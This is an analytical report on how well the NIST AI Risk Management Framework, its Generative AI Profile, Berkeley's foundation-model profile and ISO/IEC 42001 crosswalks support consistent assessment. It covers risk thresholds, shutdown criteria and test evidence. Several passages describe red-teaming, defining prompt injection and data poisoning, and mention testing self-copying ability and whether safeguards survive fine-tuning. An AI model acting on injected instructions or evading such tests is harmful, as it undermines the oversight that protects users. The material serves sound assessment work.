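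Coverage is better for the four outcomes that require evidence about the AI system itself, which have 19 actions between them. Seven belong to MEASURE 2.6, the main outcome on safety. These include checking how the system handles requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, whether people can get around its safety measures, and whether it can recover from errors. The list would help an assessor who otherwise had only the words "demonstrated to be safe", but it doesn't define "safe", and none of the 212 actions contains a numerical pass mark, a sample size or a deadline.

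Counting completed actions would be a poor way to judge the outcome. One of the seven actions under MEASURE 2.6 concerns the wellbeing of workers who see violent or sexual material while they help train a model. Their wellbeing is worth assessing, but it does not affect whether the finished system is safe to use. One of the nine actions under MEASURE 2.7, on security, is a survey of how satisfied users are with AI-generated content. Another six of the 212 actions begin with "Consider", and an assessor could hardly fail a company that says it considered something and decided against it.

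### Four actions up close

These four actions are among the more specific in the profile. Red-teaming, which appears in the second, means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Action | What it fixes | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002: set minimum thresholds and review them when deciding whether to deploy | A minimum exists and forms part of the decision | What to measure, the minimum itself and when to set it |
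| MS-2.7-007: red-team the system to assess its resilience | The kinds of attack to cover, with examples | The number of attempts, the attackers' skill and access, and how many attacks may succeed |
| MS-1.3-003: verify that the people who run structured feedback exercises aren't developing the same model | Who may not run the exercise | What counts as "directly involved" in development |
| MG-2.4-004: set and regularly review specific criteria for deactivating a system | Criteria exist and match the organisation's risk tolerance | The criteria, and how often to review them |

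A bank that plans to let a chatbot answer customers' questions about loans might set a minimum under GV-1.3-002 of 90% correct answers on a test of 200 questions, while a rival bank requires 99% on a test of 2,000. Any two assessors would agree that both banks have done what the action describes. A customer would learn something only by comparing the two minimums.

GV-1.3-002 also doesn't stop the bank from choosing its minimum after it has seen the test results. Two other actions do more to prevent this. MG-2.2-001 has the organisation compare a system's outputs with a "pre-defined" risk tolerance. GV-1.3-003 calls for a test plan and a response policy before a company develops a highly capable model, though only for weapons and hacking risks. The 72 outcomes alone give the auditor no grounds to report a tolerance that was set after the results. If the bank and its auditor adopted MG-2.2-001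 as a criterion, the auditor could compare the dates of the two and report the problem.

The red-teaming action includes a useful list of attacks, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. But the result can depend on how much testing a team does. If one in 200 attacks on the bank's chatbot succeeds, a team that makes 50 independent attempts has a 22% chance of finding the problem, while a team that makes 1,000 has a 99% chance. Both teams could truthfully report that they red-teamed the chatbot against prompt injection. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes turning the profile's actions into red-team objectives and acceptance criteria, so each user sets its own standard for passing.

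These gaps would be fairly easy to fill. A stricter version of the action might require 1,000 attempts, using prompts drawn at random from a published collection of attacks, with no more than two successes. Two assessors would then nearly always agree on whether a given set of results passes. But developers could train their models to resist the published prompts, so a pass would mean less after a year or two. Publishing the method and regularly replacing the prompts would be better.

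An assessor can test MS-1.3-003 without a numeric threshold by comparing the testers' names with the model's development records. A single name on both lists is a failure. The action is also stricter than its outcome, MEASURE 1.3, which requires only that internal experts who weren't front-line developers, or independent assessors, be "involved" in assessments. Nine developers and one outsider might satisfy the outcome, but the action rules out the nine developers. Assessors could still disagree about an engineer who wrote the testing software but never worked on the model, though such cases should be uncommon. A pass shows that the testers had some independence, but not that they were competent.

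MG-2.4-004 roughly covers the first of the six determination statements suggested earlier for MANAGE 2.4, which is that an organisation has defined which results should make it switch a system off. The criteria must be "specific" but need not be numerical. The other three actions for this outcome cover escalating incidents, fixing problems and telling people about a shutdown. None of the four calls for a drill, although MG-4.2-002, under a different outcome, calls for practising response plans for harmful content. The bank could therefore have excellent written criteria but nobody on duty at the weekend who knows how to turn the chatbot off.

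NIST had reasons for leaving the numbers out. It refers to the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety", and a cross-sectoral profile, like the framework itself, cannot set a universal error rate. But NIST could have specified more of the evidence. It could have required a minimum number of attack attempts, or ruled that nobody may set a threshold after seeing the results. Either rule could apply to a chatbot that recommends films as well as to one that discusses drug doses. Adapting the framework to a technology can settle much of the scope and evidence, but the threshold usually depends on how people use the technology.

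The gaps matter more now that Texas has tied a legal defence to this profile. The profile is also dated, because NIST considered only risks for which there was evidence in 2024 and left out more speculative ones from future systems. AI agents appear once in the 212 actions, in a list of security threats.

### Berkeley's profile for general-purpose models

In 2022, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, told NIST that the subcategories needed more detail, and it later wrote some of that detail itself. Its *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework mainly for developers of the largest models, which other companies build on for many purposes. The profile applies whether a developer sells a model, publishes it or keeps it for internal use.

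Unlike NIST, Barrett and colleagues rank the outcomes. They choose nine steps, tied to 11 subcategories, as the minimum they expect of anyone who uses the profile. This report adds the last column of the table below.

| Step | Subcategories | What an assessor would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Check the other steps at each go/no-go decision | MANAGE 1.1 | Which findings should stop a project |
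| Take on the risk work that the organisation is able or best placed to do | GOVERN 2.1 | Who is best placed |
| Set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks | MAP 1.5 | Which risks are unacceptable |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts | MAP 1.1 | What a developer should have foreseen |
| Identify whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm | MAP 5.1 | How remote a possibility counts |
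| Use red teams to find dangerous capabilities and weaknesses | MEASURE 1.1 | Whether they looked hard enough |
| Track important risks that nobody can measure yet | MEASURE 1.1, 3.2 | How often to return to them |
| Apply controls such as independent audits and gradual scaling | MANAGE 1.3, 2.3, 2.4 | Which controls this model needs |
| Report risk factors inside and outside the organisation | GOVERN 4.2 | How much detail is enough |

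MAP 1.5 and MANAGE 1.1, which have no actions in NIST's profile, are central here. The first step is one of the easiest to check, because an assessor can read the minutes of a decision to release a model and see whether the other eight steps appear in them. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers document which controls they considered and why they chose as they did. The software group BSA made a similar request when it asked NIST to require written reasons for accepting a risk.

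The step on thresholds limits how much risk a developer may tolerate. Barrett and colleagues' profile quotes a passage from the framework's introductory text, outside the 72 outcomes, under which development and deployment should stop when, for example, "catastrophic risks are present". A developer whose risk tolerance allowed such risks would clearly not be following the profile. But the developer still judges whether a catastrophic risk is present, and most of the disagreement would be about that judgment.

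Under the earlier sorting, six of the 11 priority subcategories concern records, two concern processes and three concern what people understand. None is among the four that require evidence about the AI system itself. The list is stronger than this suggests, because the guidance under MEASURE 1.1 goes well beyond the outcome's wording. The guidance includes subjects for red teams to test, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and a model's ability to copy itself. Red teams should test early versions of the model and repeat the tests on the final one, in case fine-tuning (further training for particular behaviour) has introduced new problems. If the developer plans to release the weights publicly, red teams should also check whether the model's safeguards survive further training by outsiders.

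In this guidance, Barrett and colleagues quote advice that Anthropic published in 2023, that experts should spend "100+ hours" working with a model to understand what it can do in a given subject. An assessor could check those hours against timesheets, which is a more definite test than NIST's red-teaming action allows. However, assessors could disagree about whether the 100 hours are a total or apply to each subject, which would mean 500 hours for a developer that tests five. The number also measures only effort, so a developer would meet it even if its experts found 30 dangerous abilities in 100 hours and it released the model anyway.

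A developer can't deactivate copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so MANAGE 2.4 is impossible to meet for those copies, though its wording doesn't make this obvious. In their profile, Barrett and colleagues sensibly address the problem before release. They say developers should first offer access without releasing the weights, wait to see whether serious harm emerges, and release the weights only once they have enough confidence that they are managing the risks. An assessor can easily check that the restricted stage came first, but whether it lasted long enough is a matter of opinion because the profile gives no minimum period.

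Detail can also get lost when one profile borrows from another. Barrett and colleagues include many of NIST's suggested actions and note that they shortened some. Their version of GV-1.3-003 calls for a plan to evaluate weapons and hacking risks periodically, but omits the requirement to make the plan before developing a highly capable model. An assessor working from the shorter text would miss one of the few places where NIST specifies when something must be done.

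Scope can also shift between subcategories. Barrett and colleagues accept that an organisation might set its tolerances under GOVERN 1.3 instead of MAP 1.5. This is reasonable for the organisation, but two assessors who grade subcategories separately could credit the tolerances to different ones. They might also disagree about whether MAP 1.5 is met when the tolerances are in a document labelled GOVERN 1.3.

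### The trial on four released models

*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Berkeley group applied the first version of its profile to four models that companies had already released: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. For each model, the group rated how fully the developer had carried out each of the nine steps, for a total of 36 ratings. Each rating was high, medium or low, or "unclear" where the group found too little information. The group published a rationale for every rating and later repeated the exercise on newer models for version 1.1.

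The "unclear" rating improves on SP 800-53A's "other than satisfied" and on the zeros in the White House study because it lets a reader distinguish missing information from poor performance. But a developer might prefer "unclear" to "low". A company that publishes an honest account of weak testing could look worse than one that publishes nothing, unless readers treat a lack of published information as a bad sign.

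Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial used only public information and that they applied the guidance as outsiders after release, whereas a developer would apply it during development. Relying on public information probably affects some steps far more than others. Anyone can read a company's published report on a model's risks, but very few outsiders see the minutes of a go/no-go meeting. The go/no-go decision is therefore among the hardest steps to check from outside, even though it is the easiest to check from inside the company.

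The trial also doesn't show whether two assessors would agree. The article gives no agreement figure, and the raters had written the guidance themselves, so they knew better than an outside auditor would what they meant by "reasonably foreseeable". They set out to illustrate what the steps mean for real systems, and the published rationales do this well. A second team could use them as worked examples and then rate a fifth model without consulting the first team. This would take little effort and would show how much of the first team's understanding is in the text.

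Version 1.1 left agents to future work, and in February 2026 the same Berkeley centre published a 67-page profile for them. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile's premise is that model-centred approaches can't adequately address systems that make independent decisions and may generate their own goals. For an assessor, this mainly changes the scope of the assessment. The same model might be harmless when it can only draft an email and risky when it can also send one, so a profile for agents has to specify which tools and permissions an assessment covers.

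### What a sector profile could fix

A profile for a single industry has a better chance of setting thresholds, because the people writing it know what the system will be used for. They may also use a limit that someone else has already set. Hiring, one of NIST's two examples of a use-case profile, shows how this could work.

MEASURE 2.11, on fairness, has no pass mark. US employment practice has long had a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a selection process needs scrutiny if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. A hiring profile could turn this into a test whose result doesn't depend on the company's own risk tolerance. A CV-screening tool that selects 30% of men and 25% of women would pass, because the ratio is 83%, but it would fail if it selected only 23% of women, because the ratio would then be 77%.

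The profile would also have to specify the evidence. With 40 men and 40 women, the first set of rates means that 12 men and 10 women get through. If one more woman is rejected, the ratio falls to 75% and the tool fails instead of passing. Two assessors who drew different samples of that size could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. With several thousand applicants, they rarely would unless the true ratio was very close to 80%. The scope matters too, because a tool might pass across all jobs together but fail for engineers.

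Even a complete test of this kind doesn't measure whether the tool finds good candidates. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would probably pass. The profile would need a separate threshold for candidate quality, and employers agree much less on how to measure that.

NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure, which so far exists only as the April 2026 concept note, could use external limits in the same way. A water company that uses AI to control chlorine already has legal limits on what its water may contain, and a profile could substitute those limits for the company's own tolerance under MEASURE 2.6. Other questions, such as how quickly an operator must be able to take over from the AI, have no existing answer, but an industry and its regulator could at least use incident records to settle them once for everybody.

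### Scoring schemes built on the framework

A maturity model adds a scale to the outcomes instead of adapting them to an industry. The 1-to-5 scoring model by Dotan and colleagues, discussed earlier for the disagreement its designers expected, can also be used to test what happens when a scheme adds levels without specifying the scope or the evidence.

Evaluators can score all 60 statements or, to save time, only the nine topics they fall under, such as measuring risk. They can also rate each AI system separately and combine the scores, or rate the company as a whole. These options suit a company that wants to find its own weak points, but two evaluators could give the same company different scores because one scored every statement and the other scored only the topics. Combined scores can also hide a weak system. If nine of a company's systems score 5 and the tenth scores 1, the simple average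 is 4.6, even if the tenth system decides who gets a loan.

One of the model's options is more useful to an auditor because it narrows the scope according to a fact that an outsider can check. Evaluators use only the statements that suit a system's stage of development, so they don't score monitoring after release for a system that is still being planned. A company can't easily claim that a chatbot with a million users is still in planning. By contrast, when a company leaves out an outcome as unimportant, an outsider has only the company's opinion to rely on.

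Dotan and colleagues also worded their statements to describe verifiable actions and avoided claims like "Our AI systems are fair". This should make the statements easier to score but less informative about what most readers want to know. NIST made the same trade-off in MEASURE 2.11, and adding five levels doesn't reverse it.

The choice of evidence can greatly change the result. Dotan and colleagues cite a finding that 76% of large companies in 2022 reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or public advocacy on AI, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. A scheme that accepted commitments as evidence of risk management would pass most of these companies, but nearly all of them would fail if it required an incident log.

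Strict rules about evidence can also be unfair to companies that have good processes but few documents. One start-up told Dotan and colleagues that it had working processes for AI ethics but no written company-wide policies, and worried that a maturity model would penalise it. In a company of six people, everyone may know who can switch the system off. An assessor could accept a successful shutdown drill instead of a written policy, and the drill is better evidence. A profile can therefore specify what the evidence must show without requiring one type of document.

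Dotan and colleagues tried out their model with founders, investors and AI ethics specialists, including members of the NIST team that had worked on the framework, and revised it in response. They left case studies for later. Scored examples showing what earns a 3 and what earns a 4 would help an auditor most, but the model still lacks them.

### When the company writes its own profile

A serious objection to relying on profiles is that a company can write its own, fixing the scope, threshold and evidence precisely, and still make the test easier to pass than the original outcome. Suppose the bank's chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about accounts but only 70% of questions about debt, and customers ask equal numbers of each, so its overall accuracy is 82.5%. The bank could write a profile for "account enquiries" that requires at least 90% accuracy on a test of 1,000 questions. Every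 assessor would pass the chatbot, but the test would exclude customers asking about debt, who are the most likely to suffer from a wrong answer.

A vague outcome might have served those customers better. An assessor who had only MEASURE 2.5, which requires the system to be "valid and reliable", could have looked at the debt questions and failed the chatbot, though another assessor might not have looked. Precision removes this disagreement, but it also removes the chance that a careful assessor will catch something the company would prefer to leave out. Fixing the scope, threshold and evidence therefore makes an outcome consistent but not necessarily meaningful.

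The framework already lets a company choose its outcomes and set its tolerance, so a self-written profile doesn't create this freedom, but it does put the choices on paper. When the profile is public, a journalist who reads "account enquiries only" can ask about debt. But if the bank keeps the profile confidential and its website says only that the chatbot "meets its AI RMF profile", most readers will assume that NIST or another outsider wrote the test.

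Having someone else write the profile helps only partly. Dotan and colleagues warn that many maturity models for AI ethics came from technology companies and consultancies, which have conflicts of interest in defining good governance. But independent authors also rely on industry to judge what is achievable. Barrett and colleagues based their guidance partly on what companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind already did, and developers of large models commented on the drafts. This was hard to avoid because best practice was so new, and it kept the profile realistic. But it also makes a practice that no leading company has adopted less likely to become part of the minimum.

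A workable compromise would let companies add to an outside profile but require them to disclose anything they remove. Barrett and colleagues already present the nine Berkeley steps as a minimum that developers can exceed. An auditor could start from a published profile of this kind and list every place where the company narrowed the scope, lowered a threshold or accepted weaker evidence, with the company's reason beside each. The bank would then have to explain in writing why it left out the questions about debt.

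## What crosswalks to other standards carry over

A company that already holds a certificate under another standard may want to reuse that work in an AI RMF assessment. It can cite a crosswalk, a table that maps the items of one framework to those of another, and argue that its certificate covers the corresponding AI RMF items. The argument depends on what each match in the table means, which is often less than readers assume.

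### What a row asserts

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) explains how NIST maps its cybersecurity and privacy publications to other documents. It uses the term "concept crosswalk" for the simplest kind of mapping, which shows only that two items are related. A row in a crosswalk could join two identical requirements or two that share a topic, and users have to read both texts to find out which. This style suits mappers who want to point readers to more information or who have few resources.

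A more informative style of crosswalk uses terms from set theory. In the table below, item B is "train all staff in AI risk every year", and the examples of item A are invented.

| How A relates to B | Item A | Does meeting A show that B is met? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Give every employee yearly training in AI risk | Yes |
| Superset of | Train all staff in AI risk every year and test them afterwards | Yes |
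| Subset of | Train managers in AI risk every year | Only for managers |
| Intersects with | Train managers in AI risk every year and keep their certificates | Only for managers |
| No relationship | Keep an inventory of AI systems | No |

The mapper also states whether the comparison concerns wording, meaning or results. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST outcomes about managing identities, one for "users" and the other for "individuals". The outcomes intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people. Two mappers can therefore correctly report different relationships for the same pair.

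Another style records how one item helps achieve another. "Supports" can mean helping with all or only part of an outcome, so the mapper may add a more specific label. A model card is an "example of" a way to reach MEASURE 2.1, because a company could document its tests differently. Making someone responsible for switching a system off is "integral to" MANAGE 2.4. Setting a risk tolerance under MAP 1.5 "precedes" the comparison with that tolerance in MEASURE 2.6.

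### The official crosswalks

One of NIST's top priorities for the AI RMF is alignment with international standards, including crosswalks to them. Its web page *Crosswalk Documents* lists the crosswalks below and one other, which NIST has replaced. INCITS is a US committee for information technology standards.

| AI RMF mapped to | Provider | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | Microsoft | None given |
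| ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management | INCITS | August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42005, on AI impact assessment | INCITS | August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339, on AI life cycles and applications | INCITS | April 2024 |
| AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework | NIST | October 2023 |
| AI Verify (from the Generative AI Profile) | Singapore's IMDA | May 2025 |
| Korea's guidebook for trustworthy AI | Korea's TTA | December 2024 |
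| Japan's AI guidelines for business | Japan's AI Safety Institute | April and September 2024 |
| A taxonomy of AI trustworthiness | UC Berkeley | December 2023 |
| BSA's framework for trust in AI | BSA | April 2023 |
| OECD, EU and US policy documents | NIST | January 2023 |

Outsiders made most of the crosswalks that NIST lists. Microsoft, for example, made the one to ISO 42001, though a company might cite it as NIST's. NIST staff check that a crosswalk accurately reflects the AI RMF and doesn't advertise anything, but listing one doesn't mean that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other.

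The crosswalks also differ in their level of detail. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) maps whole functions, so a single row covers all 19 GOVERN outcomes without showing which of them a given ISO clause relates to. INCITS's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 and NIST AI RMF* (2025) maps categories. The third, INCITS's *Crosswalk between NIST AI RMF 1.0 and ISO/IEC 5338:2023 and ISO/IEC 5339* (2024), discusses common ground in prose and notes that the documents originated independently.

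Microsoft's crosswalk, which NIST hosts, is the most detailed of the ISO ones. It matches each of the 72 subcategories to between one and nine ISO items, but it doesn't give the type of relationship or the reason for any match. Three rows also pair a number with the wrong title. For example, the row for MAP 1.5, on risk tolerance, lists "6.1.1 Objective". Clause 6.1.1 of the ISO standard is titled "General" and covers risk criteria, while "Objective" is the title of B.6.1.1, which covers responsible development. Microsoft presumably meant the clause on risk criteria, but a reader has to open the standard to work that out.

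Microsoft worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST is revising the AI RMF, so both columns of the crosswalk will soon need rechecking.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024). The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that an organisation must follow the main clauses to be certified. These clauses cover subjects such as leadership, risk assessment, internal audit and correcting failures.

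An annex adds 38 controls, and organisations don't have to use all of them. Each organisation writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it needs and justifies what it includes and excludes. The AI RMF has no such rule for subcategories that an organisation leaves out. A second annex, Annex B, gives guidance on each control. Organisations may modify or replace this guidance without explanation.

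An outside body audits the organisation and issues the certificate. Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, can use ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It adds rules on matters such as auditors' competence and the length of audits. ISO intends these rules to support consistent certification but, as with SP 800-53A, that aim isn't evidence that auditors agree. The rules apply to certifiers and don't set a safety standard for AI systems.

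The crosswalk makes the optional controls look more dependable than they are. It matches 34 of the 72 subcategories only to entries in Annex B, all of which belong to controls that a certified company might have excluded. These 34 include three of the four outcomes that require evidence about the AI system itself: MEASURE 2.3, 2.5 and 2.9. Somewhat fewer subcategories actually depend on optional controls alone, because Microsoft sometimes omits a relevant mandatory clause. For example, it matches MEASURE 2.11, on fairness, only to guidance on assessing impacts, although clause 6.1.4 requires impact assessment. A buyer still needs the statement of applicability as well as the certificate, but the standard requires companies to make their chosen controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

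### MEASURE 2.6 beside its ISO counterparts

Microsoft matches MEASURE 2.6, the main outcome on safety, to clause 8.2 on risk assessment and to three Annex B entries: B.6.2.4 (verification and validation), B.6.2.6 (operation and monitoring) and B.6.2.8 (event logs). The table lists the five claims in MEASURE 2.6 beside the closest ISO text.

| MEASURE 2.6 | ISO/IEC 42001 | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
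| The organisation regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks it has mapped | It assesses AI risks at planned intervals and when significant changes arise, and keeps the results (8.2) | Most of it, if the assessments cover safety |
| The system is demonstrated to be safe | The organisation defines tests and criteria, which can include safety requirements and acceptable error rates, and evaluates the system against them (B.6.2.4) | The test results, but no requirement to pass |
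| Remaining risk is within tolerance | It compares risks with its own criteria (6.1.2, through 8.2) | The comparison, but not the result |
| The system can fail safely | It documents how it deals with some causes of poor performance (B.6.2.4); logs can show when a system leaves its intended conditions (B.6.2.8) | Records of failures, but not proof that they are safe |
| Safety metrics reflect reliability, robustness, monitoring and response times | It plans monitoring, repairs, updates and support (B.6.2.6) | Monitoring, but not necessarily a metric for response times |

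Suppose the company that makes the patient-ranking tool decides that the tool may underrate at most 1% of emergencies, and testing finds that it underrates 3%. Under the ISO guidance, a company whose system misses its criteria should reconsider or manage the deficiencies. The company arranges for nurses to recheck every low-ranked patient within 30 minutes, and a manager approves the remaining risk, as clause 6.1.3 requires. An ISO auditor could reasonably conclude that the company has followed the standard. An assessor of MEASURE 2.6 would still have to decide whether the tool is safe with those checks. The auditor may not have looked at this tool, since the certificate covers the management system, and the company sets that system's scope.

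Meeting MEASURE 2.6 doesn't guarantee meeting the ISO items either. Suppose a rival company shows that its tool is safe, within its risk tolerance and able to fail safely. Its engineers watch a live dashboard but store no event logs. The company could meet MEASURE 2.6 and still fail the ISO control on event logs, which requires them at least while a system is in use. The ISO items and MEASURE 2.6 therefore overlap, but neither fully covers the other.

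The match is much closer for MAP 1.5, on documenting risk tolerances. Clause 6.1.1 requires risk criteria that help to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, so a company that passes an ISO audit has almost certainly met MAP 1.5. The ISO audit is the stricter test, although it doesn't require a number either. A company can meet MAP 1.5 with a policy of "low appetite for patient harm", but that might not satisfy the ISO clause, because the phrase doesn't help anyone decide whether 3% is acceptable.

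### Chains of mappings

Joining two mappings through a document they share loses more of the meaning. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a NIST tool that makes such links automatically for security and privacy documents. In one example, a requirement for protecting sensitive information links to one control in SP 800-53, which links to four outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. An analyst can use the chain to find the four outcomes, but not to determine which of them the requirement satisfies. Keller and colleagues call these derived links non-authoritative and warn that even an "equal" relationship doesn't mean that implementing one item achieves compliance with the other.

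Crosswalks for AI are also easy to chain. The Cloud Security Alliance has mapped its AI controls to ISO/IEC 42001, and Microsoft's table links ISO/IEC 42001 to the AI RMF. Suppose a control in any catalogue requires a company to document the servers that run each AI system. It would match the ISO control on computing resources quite well. Microsoft's table links the guidance on that ISO control to GOVERN 1.6, which requires mechanisms to keep an inventory of AI systems. A company that had documented the servers behind one chatbot would then seem to have an inventory of all its AI systems. The error is in the second link, because none of the five ISO entries that Microsoft lists for GOVERN 1.6 calls for a list of AI systems.

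Labelling each relationship helps, but some of the strongest labels no longer hold when one mapping is chained to another. The Secure Controls Framework, a large catalogue of controls, offers two mappings from March 2026 that anyone could join together. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) covers the AI RMF, and its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) covers the ISO standard. Both use set-theory labels, and the first also scores the strength of each match. It labels GOVERN 1 a "subset of" one control (score 10) and uses "intersect with" for another (score 8).

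An AI RMF item and an ISO item may both be subsets of the same control and still have nothing in common. For example, a control might require a company to document its tests before release and keep event logs afterwards. MEASURE 2.1 would fall within the first requirement and the ISO control on logs within the second. Both mappings would be correct, but a company that kept perfect logs might have no record of its tests.

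Partial overlaps can also shrink when two mappings are linked through a shared control. Suppose the control has ten parts, and the AI RMF item and the ISO item each cover eight of them. The two items must share at least six parts, but if each covers only five, they might share none. Scarfone and colleagues add that each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions, so "supports" in one may not mean quite the same thing in another.

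### One author's map of all 72 outcomes

A November 2026 mapping of the whole AI RMF shows how much judgement goes into the labels. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) compares the 72 subcategories with Saxton's own AI Adoption Controls Framework. Saxton finds that the framework's controls meet 47 subcategories directly and the other 25 in part. Saxton drafted the mapping with AI assistance on 9 November, reviewed it the next day, and rated confidence "high" for 62 rows and "medium" for 10.

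Saxton's notes make some of the judgements easy to check. Saxton marks GOVERN 1.5, on monitoring and reviewing the risk management process, as partly met. The controls include periodic reviews and an independent audit, but Saxton finds no planned monitoring between audits and no defined roles for it. Another mapper might consider the reviews sufficient and mark the outcome as met. Unlike Microsoft's table, the note lets a reader see what the two mappers would disagree about.

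Other rows are harder to judge. Saxton marks GOVERN 2.1 as directly met, but describes it only as documenting roles, responsibilities and lines of communication. The outcome also requires that staff find these clear, which is the harder part, and the row doesn't show whether the control covers it. A mapper who works from a shortened outcome will tend to find more direct matches.

If another reviewer reversed all ten medium-confidence rows, the number of direct matches could be anywhere from 37 to 57, depending on how many of those rows were originally counted as direct matches. Reversals among the 62 high-confidence rows would widen the range. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that other experts review a sample of a mapping, partly to reduce individual bias. Keller and colleagues generally prefer mappings by a document's owner, who should know best what it means. But an owner who promotes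 a framework also has a reason to find that it covers a lot.

### What an assessor can use

A crosswalk can still save an assessor a lot of work. For the patient-ranking tool, the row for MEASURE 2.6 leads to the company's risk assessments, test criteria, monitoring plans and event logs. If an ISO auditor has already examined these files, the company can give them to the assessor, who can then concentrate on the gaps. This should save the most work on outcomes that need only a record, such as MAP 1.5. For the few that require evidence about the system itself, the files are a starting point. Keller and colleagues similarly say that NIST's security mappings can help with compliance but don't demonstrate it.

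Better labels would make the search faster, but the assessor still wouldn't find a pass rule, because neither document contains one. ISO/IEC 42001, like MEASURE 2.6, lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, so even a perfect mapping would lead the assessor from one company-chosen limit to another.

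## What measurement guidance adds

A company that has set a sensible risk tolerance still needs a way to measure its system against it. In AI RMF 1.0, NIST listed this as an unsolved problem, noting that experts lacked a consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness. In its Roadmap, a companion to the framework, NIST promised to help develop benchmarks, testbeds and standard methods. It also promised guidance on setting reasonable risk tolerances and a way to measure the framework's effectiveness. NIST noted that its involvement would depend partly on resources.

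NIST has since produced a good deal on testing. The last column below is an interpretation, not NIST's own mapping.

| Guidance or programme | Date and form | Subcategories it helps with most |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA pilot (AI 700-2), on testing applications in realistic use | November 2025, report | MEASURE 2.3, 2.5 |
| Practices for automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) | January 2026, draft | MEASURE 1.1, 2.1, 2.3 |
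| Statistical models for evaluation (AI 800-3) | February 2026, report | MEASURE 2.3, 2.5, 2.13 |
| Challenges in monitoring deployed systems (AI 800-4) | March 2026, report | MEASURE 2.4, 3.1; MANAGE 4.1 |
| Templates for public AI documentation | July 2026, draft | MEASURE 2.1, 2.9 |
| AI Technology Evaluation | July 2026, testing programme | MEASURE 2.3, 2.5 |
| TEVV-Athlon (AI 200-2), on building customised tests | August 2026, draft | MEASURE 1.1, 2.1, 2.3 |
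| Taxonomy of attacks on AI (SP 2400-102) | November 2026, draft | MEASURE 2.7 |

Together, these documents directly support about ten of the 72 outcomes. None is mainly about setting a risk tolerance (MAP 1.5) or demonstrating safety (MEASURE 2.6), although the statistical work helps with both.

### Three ways to test one chatbot

NIST's research programme ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) simulates the settings in which people would use an application, to find out how, when and for whom risks materialise, according to NIST's *ARIA Design Document*. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan meals or plan a trip. These tasks stand in for more serious ones. For example, a chatbot that reveals a plot twist might also reveal private information.

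NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, red teams who tried to break their rules, and people who used them normally. Annotators judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The pilot report gives three examples, all for validity and reliability.

| Test | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
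|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red team | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each has a different application and task. Comparisons within a column are more informative. An assessor who used only the fixed prompts would give the meal planner a risk score more than twice as high as an assessor who watched ordinary users would. For the travel planner, the fixed prompts produced by far the lowest score, so neither method is reliably stricter. There were only eight fixed prompts for meals, five for travel and three for television, and a different set might have changed the scores considerably.

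The overall score also depends on the rule for combining scores. In all three examples, it equals the highest of the three scores above it. If NIST had averaged them instead, the meal planner would have scored 4.16. Taking the highest score keeps two good results from hiding a bad one, while averaging uses all the evidence, and an assessor could defend either rule. NIST at least publishes the whole tree of scores, so a reader can see where a total came from.

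The method is still new, and NIST lists measurement uncertainty and the weighting of different indicators among its planned improvements. According to Fenwick's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, NIST planned to score ten dimensions, including the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthiness, but the pilot measured one of the seven. NIST has also listed a planning manual, dated 18 September 2026, for people who want to run similar evaluations. An assessor of MEASURE 2.5 could borrow the method, but would still have to decide whether a score of 2.80 is good enough for a meal planner that people with nut allergies use.

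### What a benchmark score describes

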